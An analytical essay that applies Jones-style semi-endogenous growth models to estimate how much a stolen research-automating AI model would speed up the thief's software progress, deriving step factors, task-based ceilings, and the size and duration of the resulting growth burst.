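# A stolen research-automating AI model as a one-time boost to research labor

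## The growth model and the theft it is used to describe

A research-automating model is an AI model that can do a large share of the work of AI research. An actor that steals one gains something close to a sudden influx of researchers. In the growth models that descend from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, such an influx moves the thief forward once, and progress then continues from a higher level at its old rate rather than at a permanently faster one.

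Harjas (2026) argued in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the theft of a superhuman automated researcher would erase America's advantage "at the worst possible moment" and leave American laboratories no lead to use for safety work. A one-time gain could be enough to erase that lead, but only a lasting gain in speed would put the thief ahead of where it would otherwise have been by an ever larger factor.

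### What the thief takes

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its weights, until the model responds to its inputs in useful ways. The trained model consists of these weights, which are a large file on a computer, as Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs* points out when arguing for much tighter security. If someone copies the file, the model's developer still has its own copy and can go on using it.

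Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calls ideas nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at the same time. Somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once for a million workers to use it, but each worker still needs a computer. Weights are like the program and chips are like the computers, so a thief with a single file can run as many copies of the model as its hardware allows, each working on a different problem.

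Weights are only one of the things worth stealing. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, distinguishes them from the algorithms and tacit knowledge used in training, and from the chips that models run on. In the growth model, stolen weights add to the labor working for the thief, while a stolen algorithm adds directly to what the thief knows. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if American companies build a fully automated researcher soon, Chinese actors will probably be able to steal its training recipe and may be able to steal its weights too.

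### Research automation at the end of 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets out a useful scale for how much of a researcher's job a model can do, based on how engineers' work changes with experience. Beginners carry out tasks specified by others, such as repairing a broken button. More experienced engineers are given a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, but that share does not show who chose the problems.

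Two definitions describe the far end of the scale. Lifland and colleagues use the term Superhuman AI Researcher for roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead define R&D automatability as the point at which AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. They add that a company might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption.

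Lifland and colleagues expect AI to reach their threshold in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At the end of 2026, a fully automated researcher is still a forecast, but the leading companies already use partial automation in their daily work. The growth model does not depend on either threshold because it requires only an amount of labor. An AI model that does most of a researcher's work under some human direction supplies plenty of labor.

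### The idea production function

The core of the theory is a rule for how fast ideas accumulate, which economists call the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ S^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which here means the level of the thief's AI software. Cunningham and colleagues, who apply Jones's 1995 model to AI, define it as the inverse of the training compute (the amount of computation) needed to reach a given capability. If a better algorithm reaches the same capability with half the compute, A has doubled. A simple measure of A is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on this measure A grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

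The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per year. S is effective research labor, the combined labor of human and AI researchers measured in human-researcher equivalents. The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. Most of the model's economic content is in the two exponents, λ and β.

The duplication parameter λ determines how much more a larger workforce discovers at a given moment. If λ equals 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as much, because some of them repeat each other's work. The fishing-out parameter β determines how fast research gets harder as A rises. The name comes from the idea that the first anglers at a pond catch the easiest fish.

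Growth rates are easier to think about than absolute amounts, and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the idea stock:

growth rate of A = δ S^λ A^(−β)

Suppose a thief has 100 researchers, an idea stock A of 1, δ = 0.01, λ = 0.5 and β = 1. The square root of 100 is 10, so A rises by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 a year, or 10%. With 400 researchers, the square root is 20, so A rises by 0.2 a year, or 20%. Quadrupling the labor therefore doubles the growth rate. Once A has reached 2, the 400 researchers still add 0.2 a year because β = 1, but that is only 10% growth, the same rate that 100 researchers achieved when the software was less advanced.

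Jones himself goes back and forth between two ways of writing the equation. In the other version the exponent on A is φ, which equals 1 − β. The translation is worth having, because "ideas are getting harder to find" can mean two different things. For any β above zero, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. Only when β exceeds 1, so that φ is negative, do past discoveries make new ones harder in absolute terms. When β lies between 0 and 1, past discoveries help, but less than proportionally: a doubled idea stock raises the yearly output of new ideas without doubling it. With research labor constant, a doubling of A has these effects:

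| β | φ | Yearly addition to A | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | rises 41% | falls 29% |
| 1 | 0 | unchanged | halves |
| 2 | −1 | halves | falls by three quarters |

Published estimates for different technologies fall on both sides of 1. But whether a theft yields a lasting gain in speed depends first on whether β is above zero.

### Romer's model and Jones's reply

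In 1990 Paul Romer published a growth model in which β is zero and λ is 1, so the growth rate is δS, research labor times a constant. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and the higher rate lasts as long as the researchers stay, because past discoveries help new research exactly enough to offset the growing difficulty of each further percentage gain. In this model, a thief that went from 100 to 400 researchers would progress four times as fast from then on, even if it never hired anyone again.

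Jones replied in 1995 that research labor in the advanced economies had risen for decades, but growth had not sped up. Romer's equation implies that the additional research labor should have produced faster growth.

Later data have made the mismatch hard to dismiss. Jones reviews a 2020 study he wrote with Nicholas Bloom and others on research effort and productivity in the whole American economy and in particular industries. The clearest example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971. That growth of about 35% a year held steady for decades, but by the end of the period the industry was putting in 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s. If β were zero, that extra effort would have raised the growth of chip density from 35% a year to more than 600%. The study found that the effort needed for each percentage gain rose in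 almost every area it covered, including crop yields and medicine.

Jones has an obvious interest in his own theory, but others reach much the same conclusion. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and the economy, notes that good evidence for deciding between growth theories is hard to get, but finds that the account with β above zero does relatively well at explaining both the steadiness of recent growth and growth in the much poorer economies of earlier centuries. For AI software in particular, Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of past algorithmic progress that also put β above zero, so long as nothing else feeds back into research. Romer's case of steady growth with fixed labor also requires β to be exactly zero. Growth fades if β is even slightly positive and accelerates if it is even slightly negative.

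### Levels and growth rates

Models with β above zero are called semi-endogenous. Growth comes from research inside the economy, which is the endogenous part, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which the model takes as given. To see why, consider a balanced growth path, on which every quantity grows at a constant rate. The growth rate of A is δ S^λ A^(−β). For it to stay constant, S^λ and A^β must rise at the same speed, so that extra labor just offsets the extra difficulty. Let n be base growth, the yearly growth rate of the thief's own research labor without the theft, in log points (for small changes, close to percentages). Then λn must equal β times the growth rate of A, which gives trend growth:

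g* = λn/β

Trend growth does not depend on the size of the workforce. In the example above, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a thief whose research labor grows by 0.20 a year has trend growth of 0.10, whether it began with 100 researchers or 400.

Along a balanced path, the idea stock is proportional to S^(λ/β), so a larger research workforce puts the path higher. The exponent λ/β is the return to research, the percentage rise in the long-run idea stock from one percent more research labor. In the example it is 0.5, so a thief that permanently has four times the labor it would otherwise have had ends up with twice the idea stock at every later date, while the stock grows at the same rate on both paths. This lasting change in the height of the path is a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate, which the theft could produce in this model only by raising n or changing λ or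 β.

Jones uses education as an example of a level effect. Suppose each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and every researcher gets 20 years of it. Researchers are then much more productive than they would be with no schooling, but the quality of the workforce does not keep rising. Similarly, a stolen model of fixed ability running on a fixed number of chips adds a great deal of labor on the first day, but that amount does not grow afterward.

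Level effects can still be large and take decades to play out. In Jones's model, population growth is the only source of growth in the very long run, but by his accounting it explains about 20% of American growth since 1950. The rest came from better education, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research. None of these can continue forever, so most of the growth in this period came from one-time gains.

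The distinction between effects on levels and effects on growth rates also holds in richer models. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) adds physical capital and saving, and in its semi-endogenous case population growth still drives long-run growth, while saving and research intensity mainly set levels. The same paper shows that the innovation process can become unstable and, under stronger conditions, produce cycles, so the simple model's smooth return to trend need not hold in richer models.

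### From an economy to a thief

Researchers who study AI progress rely heavily on this equation, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a Jones-style model as the canonical choice in that small literature. Using the equation to describe a theft is a direct application of standard growth theory, but no published paper appears to have done so. The closest work is probably *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models rivals under an agreement to restrain AI development. In that model, a follower does its own research and closes part of its gap to the leader as the leader's knowledge diffuses, but it receives no sudden addition of labor.

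Applying the model to a single actor rather than an economy requires some care. Jones warns against applying it to individual countries because ideas cross borders. Luxembourg, for example, also grows through ideas invented elsewhere. Similarly, a thief can read published papers and study its competitors' products, so its idea stock would rise somewhat even if its own staff invented nothing. The simple model omits this inflow and therefore overstates how much the thief's progress depends on its own labor.

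S also simplifies research by measuring it as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this hides the difference between efficiency (how few resources a model needs to do research tasks) and capability (which tasks it can do at all). Ten thousand copies of a model that cannot choose a good research problem may add up to a very large S and still leave the thief waiting for the few people who can choose one.

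## Counting a stolen model as researchers

The idea production function has research labor, S, as an input, but a thief steals a file of weights. How much labor the file supplies depends on how many copies of the model the thief can run, how fast they work and how good their work is.

### Copies, speed and quality

Running a trained model uses inference compute, which is separate from the training compute used to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief with 100 researchers has enough chips to run 500 copies of the stolen model at once. Each copy works four times as fast as a person and runs 168 hours a week, while a person works 40. Together the copies match the working time of 500 × 4 × 4.2 = 8,400 people. If that time is worth a quarter as much as the same amount of researchers' time, the copies count as 2,100 researchers. Effective research labor rises from 100 to 2,200,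 so the step factor k is 22.

Quality is the hardest of these numbers to measure, and some published counts leave it out. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday in mid-August 2026. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task on its own.) As the title suggests, this ratio may largely reflect the fact that a machine can run around the clock, which amounts to three eight-hour shifts a day. The count also gives an agent-workday spent on a dead end the same weight as one that ends in a discovery.

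Cunningham and colleagues bring quality into the count with a compact formula for the number of effective AI researchers:

N = K · C^γ

Here K is the quantity of inference compute (distinct from the step factor k), C is the model's capability, and γ sets how much extra capability is worth compared with extra compute. Doubling the chips doubles N. Cunningham and colleagues define C as the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. With that definition, they put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3. One more ECI point raises N by 16% to 35% on the same chips, and ten more points raise it by a factor of 4.5 to 20. The range is wide and the evidence for it is thin. The estimate combines results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is out of date.

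The thief gets C with the stolen weights but has to supply K. The formula also gives N only in proportional terms. Turning that into a headcount requires knowing how much compute a given model uses to match one researcher, and AI companies publish almost nothing about the inference they use for research.

### What the 2026 figures measure

Most of the available evidence concerns how much AI adds to the work of the people who use it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question, and their speed by 3. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value, because people with access to AI take on extra tasks that are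 now quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. These tasks would have taken a long time by hand but matter little to the project. One of the value questions, which comes close to measuring S, was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

Even the lower figures may be too high. In a METR study from early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR's employees, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the 2026 survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains.

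Anthropic staff gave a higher estimate of their own productivity gain, roughly fourfold, when polled for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the April 2026 document describing the model's abilities and risks). Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate.

Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But code is an intermediate product. Kwa, a METR researcher, analyzed this figure, and the discussion of that analysis includes a useful bound. If engineers used to spend half their time on coding and half on everything else, and each piece of code still needs as much of the other work as before, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. So an eightfold rise means the other work has become faster too, or each piece of code now gets less of it. Some of the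 additional code may be code nobody would have bothered to write before.

OpenAI's figure is the most dramatic but the least informative about labor. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures K, or part of it, and has no starting point, so the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. In their calculations, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research spending on inference is still small compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

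METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main source of evidence about research output rather than people's impressions of it. A small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project convert the doubled pace and the 80% share into a 1.7-fold acceleration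 due to AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This speed-up is relative to another AI model rather than to no AI, but that is also the relevant comparison for a thief that already has a weaker model of its own.

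### From a productivity figure to a step factor

None of these numbers is a step factor. Some describe labor and others describe the pace of progress, which rises less than proportionally with labor. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips available for research. With compute fixed, making progress 1.7 times as fast takes 1.7^(1/0.55), or about 2.6, times as much labor. This is why Lifland and colleagues regard a 1.7-fold acceleration as a much bigger deal than employees who are 1.7 times as productive. Four times as much labor makes progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast, so the Mythos poll and METR's estimate for Anthropic are closer than they look.

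Tadepalli argues that compute probably did not stay fixed. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for testing their ideas, and some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI would then come from the chips. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but this does not cover chips used for research experiments. Someone who steals the weights does not get the extra chips, so if Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's acceleration overstates what its models would do for someone who had only the models.

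The productivity figures also depend on other circumstances of the developer. By Tunguz's account, OpenAI's researchers use up to $2.5 million of inference a year. A thief with less compute per researcher should expect a smaller gain per person. But if the thief runs thousands of copies with little supervision, a survey of people who work with AI will miss much of the copies' labor.

The step factor k compares effective research labor S just after the theft with S just before it, and the earlier amount includes the contribution of any AI the thief was already using. Suppose the thief's staff were twice as productive with their own model as with no AI, and are four times as productive with the stolen one. The theft has then doubled S, so k is 2, not 4.

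A calculation by Cunningham and colleagues shows that AI labor can grow much faster than research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If the fourfold gain from the Mythos poll were true and had built up over that range, each point would have raised research productivity by about 9%. But in their formula for N, each point adds 16% to 35% to AI labor. One reason for the difference is that AI labor is only one of several research inputs. In a company that divides its budget efficiently, increasing an input by 1% raises total research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. If inference made up a fifth of the research budget, one more ECI point would add only about 3% to 6% to research effort.

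### The objection to a single labor total

The method so far assumes that AI labor can always be added up. Karthik Tadepalli objects to this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If research labor were a single total, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and his objection seems sound.

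The quality term in N = K · C^γ does not remove the problem, because it only sets how many weaker researchers can replace a better one. With γ in the range given above, the formula implies that a lab could make up for the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 by giving the older model about 11 to 120 times as much compute. That may be roughly right for routine coding, but it is much less believable for a research problem that the older model cannot solve at all.

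How much this matters depends on which model the thief steals. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Such a model is not much like a crowd of first-year students. Still, research has many parts, and making one kind of decision well does not show that a model can do all of them.

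### A ceiling on what copies can add

Tadepalli replaces the single total with a model in which research consists of many tasks. Each task i gets some amount of labor r(i), and together they produce research capacity R:

R = ( ∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))

The integral runs over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli assumes it is between 0 and 1, which makes the tasks complements. For example, running experiments more carefully does little for a project with a badly chosen question. At σ = 0, the task with the least labor determines the total.

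People can do every task, but AI can do only a share α of them. To find the most that AI can contribute, suppose that AI labor is unlimited. The L human researchers then leave the automated tasks to the AI and spread out over the remaining 1 − α, so that each of those tasks gets L/(1−α). Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and the automated tasks, with unlimited labor, contribute nothing to the integral. What remains is

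(1−α) · (L/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising this to the power σ/(σ−1) gives (1−α)^(σ/(σ−1)) · L/(1−α), which simplifies to

maximum research capacity = L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ = 0 and AI takes over half of the tasks, capacity doubles, because people can put twice as much work into the other half. With a higher σ, the ceiling is higher, because abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the rest.

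Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61, which he takes from a model of AI automation built by the research group Epoch AI. With half of the tasks automated, unlimited copies then raise research capacity at most about 5.9-fold. With 80% automated, the limit is about 62-fold. The table applies his full formula, which also covers limited amounts of AI labor, to the thief with 100 human researchers:

| AI labor added (researcher equivalents) | Simple total | Capacity with 50% of tasks automated | Capacity with 80% automated |
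|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2,100 | 2,200 | 480 | 1,590 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 546 | 3,250 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 591 | 6,200 |

The second row is the example from the start of the section, where the simple total gave a step factor of 22. The task model gives 4.8 if the stolen model can do half of the tasks and about 16 if it can do 80%. In the first row, the simple total is exactly right, as it is whenever AI's share of the combined labor is no larger than the share of tasks it can do, because people can then move between tasks until every task gets the same amount of work. The simple total is too high when a thief has far more copies than suitable work for them.

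These ceilings are very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research. With half of the tasks automated, Tadepalli's range of σ values, 0 to 0.83, gives ceilings from 2-fold to 59-fold. Some evidence from other sciences points to a value slightly below his. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) draws on a study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It found that research inputs were complements in every field, and its estimate for the median field is equivalent to a σ of about 0.5. At that value the two ceilings fall to 4-fold and 25-fold. However, the study looked at differences between human researchers, not at machines.

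Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. In his model, machines already do half of all research tasks and account for a third of spending. Infinitely capable AI would make progress at most 4 times as fast if it took over a quarter of the remaining human tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if it took over 90% of them. He applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which millions of AI copies think at 10 to 100 times human speed. If more than half of the human tasks cannot be done on a computer, even those copies will not make progress ten times as fast.

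The remaining parameter, α, is the share of tasks that a model can do. There is no public list of AI research tasks to count it from, so Tadepalli infers its growth from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Tadepalli makes the crude assumption that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. For a model that can do half of the tasks, one doubling raises α to 80% and the ceiling from 5.9-fold to 62-fold. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

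The 60% comes from fitting a curve to only 96 tasks, and Tadepalli allows a range of about 30% to 73%. Even at the low end, a thief with plenty of chips could gain more by stealing a slightly later model than by buying more hardware. The ceiling also may not last. If AI can do every task, human labor is no longer a bottleneck, and human and AI labor add together again. Tadepalli says his model is not suited to that case.

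### Measuring the step as research output

The growth model can accommodate the objection if k measures the change in research output rather than in headcount. If the thief's research capacity goes from 100 to 480, k is 4.8, however many copies are running. Tadepalli does much the same thing when he puts R in place of S in Jones's equation. But nobody can then work out k from the weights and chips alone, because it also depends on the mix of tasks and on the people the thief already employs.

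Tadepalli's task model leaves out the limit set by experimental compute. Researchers have to test new ideas by training and running models, which takes chips that could otherwise run copies of the stolen model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Suppose the thief in the example has to take half of the chips it uses for experiments to run its 500 copies. Under Greenblatt's formula, 22 times the labor with half the experimental compute makes progress about 4 times as fast (22^0.55 × 0.5^0.45). If the thief could keep all of its experiments going, progress would be about 5.5 times as fast.

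The exponents in Greenblatt's formula add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress, with no loss from duplication. In the growth model, the step, measured as research output, is therefore a k of 4 with a duplication parameter λ of 1. Combining a k of 4 with a λ of 0.55 would count the shortage of compute twice and make the boost look too small.

It is unclear how tightly experimental compute limits research. Cunningham and colleagues say the main attempt to estimate how well labor can substitute for compute was inconclusive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic has already roughly doubled its pace by adding labor without running into a compute bottleneck. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck claims, although compute could still become a constraint later. But Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's experimental compute grew along with its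 AI labor. If so, the added labor may not explain the whole doubling, which makes it weak evidence about a thief who gains the labor but has to run it on the chips it already owns.

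## The burst of growth after the step

Suppose that from the moment of the theft onward, the thief has k times the effective research labor it would otherwise have had. If its own workforce grows, the stolen model's contribution must grow in proportion, for instance because the thief keeps adding chips to run more copies. A fixed addition of labor behaves differently. With the constant multiple k, the idea production function determines the later path of the idea stock A and can be solved exactly.

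### A constant research base

In the simplest case, the thief's research labor, S, is constant apart from the one-time boost from the theft. The idea stock, A, grows at the rate δ S^λ A^(−β). On the day of the theft, S rises by a factor of k and A has not yet changed, so growth jumps from its old rate, g0, to k^λ g0. Growth then falls back as A rises.

To see how quickly this happens, it helps to follow A^β instead of A. By the chain rule, A^β changes at the rate β A^(β−1) × dA/dt. Substituting δ S^λ A^(1−β) for dA/dt makes the powers of A cancel:

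d(A^β)/dt = β δ S^λ

Everything on the right is constant, so A^β rises in a straight line, and the theft makes that line k^λ times as steep. With A0 for the idea stock at the theft and t for the years since then, the path is

A(t) = A0 (1 + β g0 k^λ t)^(1/β)

Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, calls this pattern quasi-arithmetic growth and β the damping coefficient. At β = 1, A gains the same amount every year. As β approaches zero, the damping disappears and growth becomes exponential.

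Growth is proportional to S^λ/A^β. The theft raised the top of this fraction by a factor of k^λ, so growth is back at g0 once A^β has risen by the same factor. Relative to its starting value, A^β has to gain k^λ − 1, and it gains β g0 k^λ a year. Dividing the distance by the speed gives

years until growth is back at g0 = (1 − k^(−λ))/(β g0)

A larger step lengthens the climb, but it raises the speed by nearly the same proportion. The time can therefore never exceed 1/(β g0), however large the step. For the thief with 100 researchers, an idea stock of 1, λ = 0.5, β = 1 and growth of 10% a year, that limit is ten years:

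| Labor after the theft | k | Growth just after the theft | Idea stock when growth is back at 10% | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 20% | 2 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 10 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000% | 100 | 9.9 |

The gain from the theft keeps increasing after growth returns to its old rate, because growth with a constant workforce would have slowed without the theft too. After five years, the original 100 researchers would have raised the idea stock to 1.5, and growth would have fallen to 6.7% a year. With 400 researchers, the stock is 2 and still growing by 10% a year. The ratio between the two stocks keeps rising toward k^(λ/β), which is 2 in this example.

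Equivalently, the thief moves along its old path at k^λ times its old speed. The 400 researchers do in five years what 100 would have done in ten, and in ten years what 100 would have done in twenty. The thief's lead over its own no-theft path, measured in years, grows forever even though the ratio of the idea stocks levels off, because progress on the no-theft path becomes so slow that even a modest difference in A takes a very long time to cover.

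### A growing research base

Constant labor is a poor assumption for the AI industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Suppose instead that the thief's own labor grows at rate n, and that before the theft the thief was on its balanced path, with trend growth g* = λn/β.

The growth rate g equals δ S^λ A^(−β), so its own proportional change depends on how fast S and A are growing:

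(dg/dt)/g = λn − βg

On the balanced path the two terms cancel. Cunningham and colleagues use this to estimate the return to research. If A grows steadily, dividing its growth rate by that of research effort gives λ/β, without measuring λ and β separately. Just after a theft, g is k^λ times its trend, so the second term is larger than the first and growth starts to fall.

Solving the equation takes one trick, which is to work with u = 1/g. Since du/dt = −(dg/dt)/g², substituting the expression for dg/dt gives

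du/dt = β − λn u

This equation describes something that settles toward a fixed value, like a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature. The fixed value is β/(λn), or 1/g*, and the distance to it shrinks at the rate λn. Immediately after the theft, u is k^(−λ)/g*, so the distance is (1 − k^(−λ))/g*. After t years a fraction e^(−λnt) of that distance remains. Turning u back into g gives the path of growth:

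g(t) = g*/(1 − (1 − k^(−λ)) e^(−λnt))

At t = 0 this equals k^λ g*, the initial jump. As t increases, the exponential term approaches zero and growth falls continuously toward its trend rate g*, without dropping below it. This simple model therefore has none of the cycles that can arise in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*.

Growth bursts after the theft because the thief gains a workforce large enough for much harder problems while easier ones are still unsolved. Progress is fast until the extra labor has worked through the easier problems.

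With a growing base, growth after the step again has an upper limit, however large the step. Even if k were infinite, growth t years after the theft would be g*/(1 − e^(−λnt)). A very large step raises early growth, but it cannot prolong the burst much.

### The lasting gain and the time advance

The rule that A^β rises by β δ S^λ a year still holds when labor grows. It means that A^β is a running total of past research, with each year's research counted as S^λ and multiplied by a constant. On the no-theft path, a share e^(−λnt) of the total at time t comes from research done before the date of the theft, and the rest comes from research done afterward. The theft multiplies the later part by k^λ and leaves the earlier part alone. If Ā is the idea stock the thief would have had without the theft, then

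(A/Ā)^β = e^(−λnt) + k^λ (1 − e^(−λnt))

Over time, research from before the theft becomes a negligible share of the total, so the right-hand side approaches k^λ. The final gain in A is a factor of k^(λ/β), which is the level effect of having k times the labor on a balanced path.

Dividing the logarithm of the gain by trend growth converts it into years. The final log gain is (λ/β) ln k and trend growth is (λ/β) n, so the return to research cancels:

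final time advance = (ln k)/n

Neither β nor λ appears in this result. Without the theft, labor at time t would be S0 e^(nt), where S0 is the amount just before the theft. With it, labor is k S0 e^(nt), which equals S0 e^(n(t + (ln k)/n)). Multiplying labor by k therefore moves its whole path forward by (ln k)/n years, the time it takes to grow k-fold. Labor is the only outside driver of progress in this model, so the idea stock eventually moves forward by the same number of years. λ and β determine how much software progress those years contain and how soon the thief gets the benefit.

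The thief gains the labor of a later date but not the ideas that researchers would have found by then, so it does not get the full advance at once. Its A^β stays below that of the fully advanced path by a constant (k^λ − 1) A0^β, which matters less as A^β grows.

This makes the time advance easier to estimate than the gain in A. Staff numbers and chip purchases give some indication of n, while analysts have to infer β from noisy records of past progress. The step factor k is hard to measure, but the time advance depends on its logarithm. If analysts believe k is 10 when it is 5, they overestimate the final time advance by (ln 2)/n, the time the thief's own labor takes to double.

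### How soon the gain arrives

A natural measure of the burst's speed is the time the thief needs to collect half of the final log gain. This is also when it has half of its final time advance, since the advance is just the log gain divided by g*. At that moment (A/Ā)^β equals k^(λ/2), the square root of its final value. Putting this into the equation for the gain and solving for the exponential gives

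e^(−λnt) = (k^λ − k^(λ/2))/(k^λ − 1) = 1/(1 + k^(−λ/2))

and therefore

half-time = ln(1 + k^(−λ/2))/(λn)

For a tiny step, the half-time is close to (ln 2)/(λn). It gets shorter as k increases, so larger steps produce a larger share of their gain early. With a large k, a few months of research can increase the running total severalfold, while another few months at the same pace add a much smaller proportion.

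An illustrative thief has λ = 1, β = 0.93 and n = 0.86. Setting λ to 1 fits a k that measures research output after any losses from duplication. An n of 0.86 means that research labor grows 2.4-fold a year, within the range for staff growth at the leading companies. Trend growth is then 0.86/0.93, or 0.92 log points, so A grows 2.5-fold a year. That is about the rate at which training a model to GPT-2's level has become cheaper. The return to research is 1.08. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 in their rough calibration because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year.

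If the theft doubles this thief's labor, the final gain in A is about 2.1-fold, the final time advance is 0.8 years and the half-time (the time for half of the log gain to arrive) is 7.5 months. If it multiplies labor by ten, the gain is about 12-fold, the advance is 2.7 years and the half-time is 3.8 months. The k of 4 from the earlier example with scarce experimental compute gives a 4.4-fold gain, an advance of 1.6 years and a half-time of 5.7 months.

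The next table gives the growth rate of A in log points a year. The last column is the limit that applies however large the step.

| Time since the theft | No theft | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 | Limit for any k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.85 | 3.70 | 9.25 | None |
| 3 months | 0.92 | 1.55 | 2.34 | 3.37 | 4.78 |
| 6 months | 0.92 | 1.37 | 1.81 | 2.23 | 2.65 |
| 1 year | 0.92 | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.49 | 1.60 |
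| 18 months | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| 2 years | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

With k = 10, the idea stock initially grows by about 2.5% a day instead of 0.25%. It grows 18-fold in the first year, 3.5-fold in the second and 2.8-fold in the third, compared with 2.5-fold a year without the theft. After two years, the growth rate is within 20% of trend for every step in the table, and it would be at most 22% above trend however large the step.

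The levels are much further apart than the growth rates:

| Time since the theft | Gain in A, k = 2 | Time advance, k = 2 | Gain in A, k = 10 | Time advance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2-fold | 0.2 years | 3.0-fold | 1.2 years |
| 6 months | 1.4-fold | 0.3 years | 4.6-fold | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 1.6-fold | 0.5 years | 7.1-fold | 2.1 years |
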